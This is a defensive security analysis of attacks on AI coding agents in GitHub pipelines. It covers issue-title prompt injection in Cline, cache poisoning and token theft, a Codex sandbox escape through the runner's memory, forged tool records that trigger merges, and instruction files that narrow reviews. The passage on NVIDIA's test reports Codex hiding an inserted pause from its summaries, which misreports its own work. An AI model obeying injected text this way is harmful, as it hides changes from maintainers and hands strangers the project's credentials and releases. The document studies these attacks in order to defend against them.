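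The third step used to be slow. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that GitHub removed excess cache entries only every 24 hours until November 20, 2025, when it began removing them as soon as a repository's cache passed 10 GB. After that change, an attacker could empty and refill a cache within minutes, in a single run. In December, Khan added this technique to a tool he had already published to demonstrate cache poisoning.

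GitHub's June 2026 restriction on the cache blocks the fourth step for a sorter like Almanac's. If the sorter tries to save files there, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues without saving. But the restriction depends on who can trigger the event, not who wrote the text that the run reads, so scheduled runs keep full access. If Almanac's maintainers had the sorter process each day's issues in a nightly batch, it could write to the cache again, even though strangers would still supply everything it read. Maintainers can close this gap with a setting that GitHub added in September. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes the setting as a least-privilege control for the cache.

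### Credentials for test releases

Almanac would be an awkward target for this attack because it publishes only every few weeks. Before the next release, the poisoned entry might expire, or a change to the list of libraries might change the key. A project that publishes a test version every night is an easier target because the attacker has to wait a day at most.

Maintainers may also guard nightly releases less carefully, since the people who install them expect faults. This is risky because registries often issue a credential for a whole package, or for everything one publisher owns, rather than for nightly releases alone. A token stolen from the nightly workflow can then publish a regular release, even if the regular release workflow is well protected. Cline's nightly credentials could publish regular releases in this way.

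### Cline, from December 2025 to February 2026

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude responded to new issues. The workflow used Anthropic's GitHub action with a setting that let any GitHub user trigger it, put the issue's title into the prompt, and let Claude run shell commands. The maintainers had restricted the repository token so that it could read code and write to issues but not change the source. The only other secret in the job was the API key for Claude.

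Khan found the flaw before the end of the month and tested it on a copy of the repository, using his own API key and a workflow that differed only in its logging. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and included an instruction for Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. The fake error message also exploited the weakness that Fu and colleagues later measured in CARI.

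Khan worked out the rest of the route from Cline's workflow files. Only the nightly release workflows, not the regular one, restored files from the cache, and they held credentials for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute Cline's extension for code editors. The marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, so the nightly token also covered the regular extension. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and regular versions of its command-line tool, so even a limited token would have covered both.

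Cline later told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But the approval protected only the workflow, so anyone with the token could still publish from their own computer.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8, sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18 and emailed the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

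Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials that day, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which listed none as active. The exposed token didn't appear on that page. On February 10, Khan received an anonymous email from somebody claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed it on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

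At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous release, but the package now included an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the right token. Cline's code editor extension, which has far more users, was unaffected.

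Cline calls the payload benign and says it delivered no malicious code. OpenClaw is a legitimate project that users normally choose to install, but Cline 2.3.0 installed this second agent without asking. The attacker could have used the same script to install anything else.

### What is known about the theft

Most accounts say the attacker got the npm token by hijacking Claude through an issue. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, says an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" that Khan had disclosed. These accounts are probably right, but the public evidence is weaker for the early steps of the attack than for the later ones.

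| Step | Khan's test | Evidence about the attacker | Cline's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An issue makes Claude run commands | Worked on a copy of the repository | No malicious issue or log published | Says an attacker could have done this |
| The attacker poisons the cache | Not part of the test | Suspicious failures in nightly runs | Says an attacker could have done this |
| The attacker steals the npm token | Not part of the test | Anonymous claim to hold working credentials | Confirms the exposure, but not the method |
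| The attacker publishes a release | Not attempted | Version 2.3.0 | Confirms it |

The failures in the second row occurred between January 31 and February 3. Khan's tool alters the standard checkout step so that its cleanup runs the attacker's code at the end of a job. If the alteration goes wrong, the cleanup fails without printing anything, which almost never happens otherwise. Khan found this pattern in several of Cline's nightly runs and concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with his own tool. He considered the issue workflow the most obvious way in but said he couldn't be sure.

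The timing supports him. When Khan published on February 9, Cline promptly removed the issue workflow and stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows, so anyone who first learned of the flaw from his post would have had very little time to exploit it. The thief more likely acted earlier, perhaps during the suspicious runs. A log of Claude following instructions in a hostile issue would settle the question, but Cline has not published one and says only that an attacker "could" have used that route.

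### The 4,000 downloads

The usual measure of the damage is about 4,000 downloads over the eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), which reproduces a report by The Hacker News, attributes the figure to the security company StepSecurity. Cline gives no figure of its own, and there doesn't appear to be a second, independent count.

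Within weeks, people were reporting the number of downloads as a number of compromised computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a blog post by grith.ai, but the passage it quotes mentions only "approximately 4,000 downloads". The number of compromised computers could be lower or higher. Automated pipelines may download a package again on every run, and security companies and mirror sites download new releases without using them. Some people also turn off installation scripts, which would have prevented OpenClaw from being installed. But a company that keeps its own copy of a package can supply many computers from one download.

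Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script ran on some machines. The attack probably affected fewer than 4,000 developers, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

### Depi's route to the Codex package

In November 2026, two researchers at the security company Depi described a longer attack chain against OpenAI. Worty and Madder (2026) write in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that a flaw in Codex "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. Depi sells a platform that looks for such attack paths, and began investigating when customers told it that its warning about Codex must be a false alarm.

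Depi's attack got in through OpenAI's issue labeler, the workflow on which Almanac's sorter is modeled. The two-agent workflow that Meged attacked was a different one in the same repository. OpenAI had acknowledged the labeler's flaw to Wang and colleagues by May. In *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) explains how Depi's attack worked.

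The researchers wrote an issue that got Codex to run shell commands. They compressed and encoded the harmful part to disguise it. The commands ran in a sandbox that restricted access to files, other programs and the network. The job's tokens also weren't in the agent's environment, so Codex couldn't just print them.

The tokens were, however, in the memory of the runner, the program that GitHub uses to run each job. The runner uses Microsoft's .NET software, which creates a channel for debugging tools in the machine's temporary folder. The sandbox blocked ordinary network connections but not this channel. The researchers used it to read the runner's memory and extract the repository token and a second token that the runner uses for GitHub's own services.

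With that access, an attacker could prepare a poisoned cache for a more privileged workflow that builds and tests Codex. The altered file would run during the tests. The attacker would then create a fake Codex release and wait for a maintainer to delete it, because deleting it would start a workflow the attacker had prepared.

That last workflow could obtain an identity token, a short-lived credential that proves to npm which project the workflow belongs to. With this arrangement, which npm calls trusted publishing, projects don't have to store a permanent publishing token that someone could steal. But anyone who controls the right workflow while it runs can publish as the project.

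The researchers didn't publish a malicious version of Codex. According to Antipov, they demonstrated the commands and the token theft in their own test environment. They also tested the escape with a sandbox that let the agent write to its working folder, while OpenAI's public configuration used a read-only sandbox. Antipov therefore doesn't consider the full chain completely proven for the setup OpenAI ran. Worty and Madder claim control over the pipeline, which is much more than Antipov considers proven.

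GitHub's June restriction on the cache is a further obstacle, because it should cover the labeler's runs. Worty and Madder say they began working together about six months before they published, so they may have found the route before or after the change. Antipov says only that the cache step depends on a workflow's particular permissions.

Depi reported the chain through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. By November 15, OpenAI had replaced the agent in the labeler with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. A stranger may still be able to influence the labels. The exact date of the fix does not appear to be public, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the chain beyond allowing Depi to disclose it. It paid an initial $1,000 and was still assessing the final reward in mid-November. The chain has no CVE, and Codex users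 don't need to update anything.

No public case appears to document every step from an injected agent to a poisoned package. Somebody published an unauthorized release of Cline, but the public record doesn't show that they got the token from a hijacked agent. In the Codex case, researchers showed how to hijack the agent at OpenAI but stopped before a release.

### TanStack

The second half of the chain works without an agent. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), publishing them took six minutes.

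The attacker got in with a pull request. TanStack's workflow for measuring how much a proposed change would add to the size of its packages used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran the contributor's code, a mistake known as a "pwn request". SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for build systems, describes how the attacker's code then poisoned the cache under a key that the release workflow would later use. When the release workflow restored the cache, the attacker's code searched the runner's memory for its identity token and used the token to publish directly to npm.

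Nobody stole a stored npm token, according to traeai's *Postmortem* (2026), a repost of TanStack's own account. The release workflow didn't reach its publishing step because its tests failed. SLSA notes that both runs that released malicious packages ended with the status "failure". An alert for packages published during a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes.

The malicious packages also carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the attacker's code had run inside the genuine release workflow. A user who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

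npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires an authenticated record from a hosted build system. Several reports said that the attestations met Level 3, which would have made the attack look like a failure of a very strict standard. Level 3 adds isolation between builds, including a rule that one build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another uses. The SLSA project argues that a system meeting Level 3 would have stopped the attack at the cache, which is close to true by definition, since the rule forbids what the attacker did. The attestations did not guarantee this isolation, though many readers assumed they did.

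The malware copied itself into projects beyond TanStack and reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that the attacker had taken a limited set of credentials from some of its internal code repositories (Sharma, *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*). It found no evidence of harm to customer data or its published software. Months later, the security company CrowdSec said someone had copied about 170 of its private repositories using a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026). The token belonged to a former employee's account.

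Malicious packages have carried valid attestations more than once. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another JavaScript package in August, all with valid provenance.

### What the agent changes

Side by side, the attacks on Cline and TanStack and the chain against Codex differ most at the start:

| | Cline | Codex | TanStack |
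|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Probably an issue that Claude read | An issue that Codex read | A pull request whose code a workflow ran |
| Way to the release | Probably a poisoned cache | A poisoned cache and a fake release | A poisoned cache |
| Credential | Stored npm token | Identity token | Identity token |
| Result | One unauthorized version | No release attempted | 84 malicious versions |

Cache poisoning was already an established technique when Cline added its agent. Attackers had used it against Ultralytics in December 2024. Stealing credentials from a build is an even older technique. According to Snyk, the Cline attack was new only in how it combined known techniques.

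The agent does let attackers take the first step in more places. Khan calls it a "low-friction entry point" to pipelines that attackers previously had to reach by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or exploiting a faulty workflow. Text alone had sometimes been enough to get in before, as with elementary-data, but only because a script mishandled it. An attacker could exploit Cline's workflow without such an error. Its maintainers had deliberately given Claude a shell and invited strangers to send Claude text, which Cline now considers "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

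An attacker who has the choice may still do better to exploit a workflow that runs untrusted code than to hijack an agent. TanStack's workflow ran whatever code the pull request contained, while a model may refuse malicious instructions, and a failed attempt can leave a suspicious issue in public view. The agent matters most in projects that no longer run outsiders' code but still let a model with shell access read text from them.

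Cline's response to the attack shows why the later steps need separate attention. Cline stopped storing long-lived npm tokens and switched to short-lived identity tokens. These would have prevented the February 17 release, because the thief could not have used one eight days after Cline shut down the vulnerable workflow. They would not have stopped an attacker already running code inside the release workflow, as TanStack found three months later. Cline also removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, which closes the path from the issue sorter to the release whether or not the attacker gets in through an agent.

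## Malicious changes that an agent writes or approves

An attacker who gets a harmful change merged into Almanac doesn't need to steal a credential, because the maintainers will publish the change themselves with the next release. Short-lived tokens and a clean cache don't help against this.

Suppose one agent repairs Almanac's failing tests, another reviews pull requests, and a maintainer reads a short summary of each change before merging it. An attacker could get the repair agent to write harmful code. He could also submit harmful code himself and get the review agent to approve it. Or he could corrupt the summary, so that the maintainer approves a change without knowing what it contains.

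Researchers have demonstrated all of these in test projects. There is no publicly known case of a hijacked agent writing or approving a malicious change that reached users, although such a change could easily pass for an ordinary bug.

### A review narrowed by an instruction file

In the GitInject experiments, Isbarov and colleagues corrupted reviews with a pull request that added a security module to a web application. The module checks a secret token sent with each request. The check should take the same time whichever character is wrong, but the submitted code used an ordinary comparison, which can stop at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures response times may therefore be able to work out the token one character at a time. But a comment in the code described the comparison as constant-time.

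Claude flagged the flaw when the pull request contained only the module. The researchers then added a CLAUDE.md with an instruction not to flag comparison operators in security code, supposedly because a separate security team reviewed them. With that file present, Claude wrote that the module handled token comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. This review attack worked on seven of the nine models.

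The exact wording of the attack didn't matter much. The researchers had a model rewrite the attack ten ways and tried each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ten versions worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the text of the pull request.

This attack needs no shell access because it only produces a review comment, which the workflow is supposed to produce anyway. The agent reads the code and posts its opinion using the same tools as in an honest review, so there is no strange command for the harness to block and no credential for a scanner to find. The only sign of the attack in the agent's behavior is a missing warning, which a maintainer would notice only if they already knew about the flaw. Restricting the agent's tools therefore did not stop the attack. Removing its permission to merge did not stop it either, although a person then had to make the final decision.

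The planted flaw was subtle, and timing differences are hard to measure over a network. The experiment doesn't show that the same models would follow instructions in a file to ignore an obvious backdoor.

GitInject also produced a case of corrupted code. In the release-tag attack, which failed when launched from outside forks, Claude also added a missing function that used the same weak comparison. The injected text seems to have asked Claude only to move the tag, so the weak comparison may have been Claude's own mistake.

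### A merge based on a forged diff

Most of the injections described so far contain a request that the agent should refuse. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's text imitates information that the agent has good reason to trust, such as who wrote a comment or what a tool returned, and so needs no request.

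An agent receives these facts in the same input as outsiders' text, with punctuation or tags separating the two. A conventional program recognizes only the exact separators, but a model infers the structure and can accept a rough imitation. In tests on GPT-5.2, forged records that used dollar signs instead of quotation marks succeeded 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a much closer imitation.

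The attack on code review works as follows:

1. The attacker opens a pull request containing malicious code. Its description includes a fake record of the agent fetching the proposed changes, together with a harmless set of changes as the supposed result.
2. A developer asks the agent to review the pull request and merge it if it looks good.
3. The agent fetches the description. The model takes the fake record as part of its own history and concludes that it has already seen the code.
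4. The agent reviews the harmless changes, finds nothing wrong and merges the real ones.

In the published example, the fake changes made a login page hide the password as the user typed it, while the real ones inserted a script into the page. Choi and colleagues confirmed the attack in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They first had to learn how each product marks its tool calls. They got the models to reveal the format, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

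All three agents asked for the developer's approval before merging, but this offered little protection. Claude Code first explained why the fake changes were fine, then showed a prompt with the merge command and a description amounting to "merge this pull request". A developer could have caught the attack by opening the pull request separately, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

An unattended pipeline has no such prompt, but an agent there can merge only if the maintainers have given it the necessary tools and permissions. For example, the Anthropic review workflow in GitInject let Claude read pull requests and comment on them. A forged diff there would presumably lead to a favorable review rather than a merge.

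The paper shows that the merge attack is possible but gives no success rate for it. The closest figures come from tests in which six models answered questions about structured data, including GitHub issues and comments. Forged data misled them in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases.

A larger experiment used AgentDojo's simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defenses, 49.1% of the 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary prompt injections. Training a model to refuse outsiders' instructions evidently does little to stop it from relying on false information they supply.

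Checking whether the agent's actions fit the user's request doesn't help much either, because the agent is still doing what the user asked. One such checker allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and sent the other 14 to a human, giving the right reason only once. Only one defense stopped every attack. It strictly tracked where each piece of data came from, and it reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

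The same technique can corrupt code as well as reviews. Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's name on an issue comment. A developer's agent, told to apply the maintainer's fix, then installed the attacker's package. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports, but the paper does not mention a fix from any of them.

### Code that the summary leaves out

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, demonstrated how to corrupt the code and the summary together. In the team's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026), the attacker controls a library that the project already uses.

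The team wrote a small program that prints a greeting, along with a malicious library for it, and asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute pause to the program, leave the pause out of its summaries, commit messages and pull request description, and add a code comment asking any AI that summarized the change not to mention the pause. Codex complied, and the pull request summary did not mention the pause.

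The altered program that NVIDIA published contains the pause and still prints the old greeting, so a reviewer who looked at the changes would have found an unexplained pause instead of the requested edit. This version of the attack works only on someone who trusts the summary, but a more careful attacker could also make the requested edit and hide something less conspicuous.

NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised library, and whether a developer would see the change. On August 19 it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the malicious library could already run code.

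OpenAI's argument is strong for a library that ships with the product, since the attacker could have put the pause in the library itself. It is weaker for a tool used only for testing, because the tool's code never reaches users, but code that it causes an agent to write might, and that code would remain after the project removed the tool. After Meged's attack on its own workflow, OpenAI protected AGENTS.md from changes by Codex. It is unclear whether that protection covers a file that a library writes during a build.

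### How often AI reviewers catch planted flaws

NVIDIA recommends having dedicated security agents check pull requests written by AI. The best recent evidence on how well this might work is *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which set AI attackers against AI reviewers. The attackers hid memory-safety bugs in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries and wrote an exploit for each. The reviewers had to find and fix the bugs without seeing the exploits. The researchers then ran each exploit on the reviewed code.

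Across 1,088 working attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The results depended heavily on the resources available to the attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked after review.

| Attacker's starting point | Attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a maintenance task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
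| The project's real fix, to imitate | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| 50 to 199 real commits, to alter | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

The first two rows roughly describe a stranger who submits one pull request. The last row assumes influence over a long series of changes, which a stranger seldom has but a hijacked maintenance agent might. The extra commits in a long series themselves make the review harder. On one set of 143 attacks of this kind, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered commits and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the full series.

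When the Claude reviewers missed an attack, they usually approved it, while GPT-6-Sol usually rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. Yang and colleagues count such a repair as a miss because the exploit still works. In a project that closes rejected pull requests without repairing them, about 21 of the 1,088 attacks would have got past GPT-6-Sol.

Running the project's existing tests did not guarantee a good review. In one case Sonnet 5 ran all 22 tests, saw them pass and approved a change that the other two reviewers caught. Reviews succeeded more often when the model wrote its own test, although a model may write one because it already suspects something.

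These catch rates would probably be lower if the reviewers hadn't been told to look for exploitable memory-safety bugs. The study also didn't measure how often they rejected harmless changes, which matters to a project that uses such a reviewer.

Attackers can also tailor the description of a change to get it approved. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 projects that use Claude Code or the review service CodeRabbit. The reviewers rejected 29 of them when the description was neutral. Stock claims, such as that an expert had written the code, did not help the attacker and sometimes aroused suspicion.

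Alexopoulos and colleagues then had a model write a persuasive description of each change and revise it after each rejection, up to ten times. This got 32 of the 33 changes approved, at an average of less than $2 per attempt. One description included a bogus mathematical proof that the code was safe, and the reviewer rated the change ten out of ten for security. When they resubmitted the successful versions, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

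An attacker can rehearse this way on a private copy, so the project's maintainers see only the final version. However, the Claude Code reviewers in this experiment used models from 2025 and could not run the code they reviewed.

Newer models seem harder to persuade. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents on about 1,000 pull requests that reversed old security fixes. The agents' instructions did not mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of the changes whatever the description claimed, while several weaker models rejected fewer than 35% under the most effective framings, which relied on claims the agent couldn't check, such as an approval in some earlier discussion. Part of the gap comes from how the pull requests were selected, because the benchmark kept only those that had already fooled at least one of two small models, both of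 which were among the eight. It also allowed the attacker only one attempt.

A persistent attacker can change the code too. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fixes whatever the reviewer complains about while keeping the vulnerability. For example, a reviewer objected that a file server's path check let users reach neighboring folders. The attacker corrected the check, and the reviewer approved the new version, which still let users reach files outside the permitted folder through symbolic links.

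Over five rounds, this method succeeded 2.5 times as often against Sonnet 5 as the best attack that changed only text or comments, and 12.5 times as often against GPT-5.5. That best attack may have succeeded much less often against GPT-5.5 to begin with, so the larger multiple does not mean that GPT-5.5 was easier to fool. But the reviewer's explanations, which help honest contributors, clearly help attackers too.

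*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. It acknowledges that a model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and that a pull request can manipulate its reviewer. Yang and colleagues' results give the proposal some support. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and only 28 of the 1,088 attacks defeated all three reviewers. But the reviewers' inputs must also be independent, because an attacker could put a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md and a GEMINI.md in the same pull request, one for each vendor's agent.

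### What human reviewers catch

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often maintainers catch a malicious change that a hijacked agent wrote or approved. The nearest studies concern ordinary flaws in AI-written code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 participants in 14 coding sessions noticed security problems without prompting. The other 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with vulnerable code.

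*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers, who knew the researchers would assess security. None produced a fully secure solution, with or without GitHub Copilot, and many did not realize their code was insecure. But these developers were completing programming tasks, and a maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request may be more suspicious.

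Deliberately harmful changes got past human reviewers before coding agents were common. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted vulnerable patches to the Linux kernel, and some got through part of the kernel's review. A backdoor in the compression software xz Utils reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in 2024, after its author had spent years making honest contributions. An engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins.

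Agents may make human review less careful by giving people more to approve. NVIDIA warns that developers who must repeatedly confirm an agent's actions can get used to approving them without looking. A maintainer who reads only the agent's summary may also miss a problem, because an attacker who controls the agent can control the summary too.

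## Is this one class of flaw or many separate bugs?

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had turned coding agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub against projects that ran them. The vendors fixed the flaws separately, and a fix to one agent did not protect users of another. Even a maintainer who has installed every update needs to know whether the flaws have a common cause, because if they do, the danger could return with the next product. Security specialists catalogue individual flaws separately from their causes.

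### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses

A CVE is one vulnerability in a specific piece of software. Its record usually lists the affected versions, so users can check whether they need to update. For example, CVE-2026-54316, which let Claude Code leak secrets through download counters on Hugging Face, doesn't affect version 2.1.163 or later.

A CWE (an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration) is a kind of mistake. CWE-89 is SQL injection, and thousands of CVEs in unrelated products are examples of it. No update can remove a CWE, though better programming tools can make it rare.

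Products can share a CVE if they contain the same faulty code. For example, a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j affected a huge number of Java programs but has a single CVE, CVE-2021-44228. If programmers at several companies make the same mistake independently, each product normally gets its own CVE, and only the CWE records what they have in common.

The catalogue lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". That title implies that developers could make the input safe by cleaning it. David C doubts this and links instead to CWE-441, the entry for confused deputies such as Hardy's compiler. CWE-441 seems a more useful label for agents in pipelines, because maintainers can limit what an agent is allowed to do but can't anticipate everything a stranger might write.

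### Three meanings of "the same flaw"

People who say that these products have the same flaw could mean any of the following:

- Shared code: the products contain the same faulty piece of software.
- Shared design: the products contain different software, but their makers or users have arranged it in the same unsafe way.
- An incurable fault: language models follow instructions in the text they read, and nobody can train or engineer this out of them.

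There is little evidence that the flaws come from shared code. Gemini CLI failed to enforce its list of permitted commands, Claude Code trusted too many commands that only read files, and two of OpenAI's agents worked in the same folder. No single patch could have fixed all three. The agents depend on some common software, such as GitHub's checkout step, which left a token on disk where attackers found it in several attacks. Plugin4Shell relied on the way Git resolves names. But none of this explains why the agents followed instructions from strangers.

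A shared design flaw is easy to confuse with an incurable fault in the models, because both involve models that can be fooled, but they differ in what a maintainer can do. If the design is at fault, Almanac's maintainers can protect themselves now by removing the sorter's shell and its write access to code, even if the model can still be fooled. The case for a shared design flaw therefore requires only that today's models be unreliable, not that their fault be incurable.

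### The argument for a shared design

The argument has four premises:

1. The agents have to read text that outsiders can write.
2. Models do not reliably keep such text from acting as instructions.
3. The agents hold authority that the outsiders lack.
4. Nothing independent of the agent checks what it does with that authority.

Any agent deployed this way is therefore exposed, whoever made it, in the sense that an outsider who finds wording that works can use the agent's authority. A particular attempt may still fail. The argument applies to deployments rather than products, since the same version of Claude Code may meet all four conditions in one project and only one in another.

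The argument resembles Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 products in which people found this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the way out. The next product then had the same problem with a different way out, as one would expect if the cause were a shared design.

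However, the trifecta is about stealing data, and an attacker targeting a pipeline may not need to steal anything. An agent with a write token can change the project's code without sending data anywhere, and a reviewing agent does harm just by leaving out a warning. The argument above therefore applies to any authority an agent has. Blocking outbound data works well for a chat assistant but leaves a pipeline partly exposed.

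### Keeping strangers out

Not every agent has to read strangers' text. A project can run its agent only for people with write access, as Anthropic's action does by default. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which outsiders' text had a path to an agent's prompt or, through a model's answer, to a sensitive command. Guards blocked that path in 362 of them (41%).

But these guards control who can start the agent, not everything it reads. A maintainer who asks Claude to review a stranger's pull request still exposes Claude to the stranger's text, and an agent that sorts issues has to read text from strangers to do its job.

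### One action behind four-fifths of the cases

In the same study, 393 of the 496 confirmed cases of agentic workflow injection (79.2%) used `actions/ai-inference`, an action that GitHub publishes, which could suggest that this is mostly one vendor's problem. The table compares the number of confirmed cases for each of five actions with the number of workflows in the study that used it.

| Action | Can restrict who starts it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
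|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

GitHub's action stands out even after adjusting for how many workflows use it. But the action is a plain model call, not an agent, and whoever wrote the workflow is responsible for the script that uses the model's output without checking it. GitHub did write one such script, in its faulty template, but copies of that template account for at most 93 of the 393 cases.

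The concentration does make the total of 496 weak evidence about coding agents, because the model has no tools in any of these 393 cases. In the other 103, an outsider's text could steer an agent that has tools. Those cases involve actions from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several smaller developers. Google's action accounts for the most, with 31, so no vendor dominates among coding agents.

Defaults also seem to matter. In the table, the two actions with a built-in control over who may start them have the lowest shares. Anthropic's base action runs the same agent as its full action but without that control, and its share is about 35 times as high. The real gap is probably smaller, because people may choose the base and full actions for different jobs, and the study's scanner tends to miss workflows in which the agent fetches a stranger's text itself, as Claude did in Anthropic's own issue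 sorter.

The three credential thefts that Guan published in April 2026 did not involve OpenAI's action, but absence from such a short list of successful attacks is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The action's control over who may start it is a real advantage. However, OpenAI had opened its own issue labeler to every GitHub user, and Meged and Depi later found ways to attack workflows in the labeler's repository.

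### How well newer models resist

The most serious objection to the argument is that models are getting better at ignoring strangers' instructions. If they become good enough at this, the second premise fails and the rest of the argument matters little.

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan offers the best independent evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a code comment or a pull request description. An attack normally counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one coding scenario, a user asked for a bug fix and the attacker tried to make the agent add a backdoor instead.

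Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, 8,648 times in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the lowest rate, Opus 4.5 was successfully attacked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks on agents doing coding tasks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, the lowest rate of the three settings.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action to target. This caveat matters less for pipelines, because anyone can often read a public project's workflow file, including the prompt, and an attacker can run a copy privately, as Khan did with Cline's. The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, and in an unattended pipeline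 nobody may be reading the agent's reply.

Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *p*) attempts. That is about 138 attempts at a 0.5% success rate and about 27 at 2.51%. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Maintainers would notice 138 strange issues in one repository, but an attacker who doesn't care which project he gets into could open one issue in each of 138 projects that had copied the same workflow, which maintainers would be less likely to notice.

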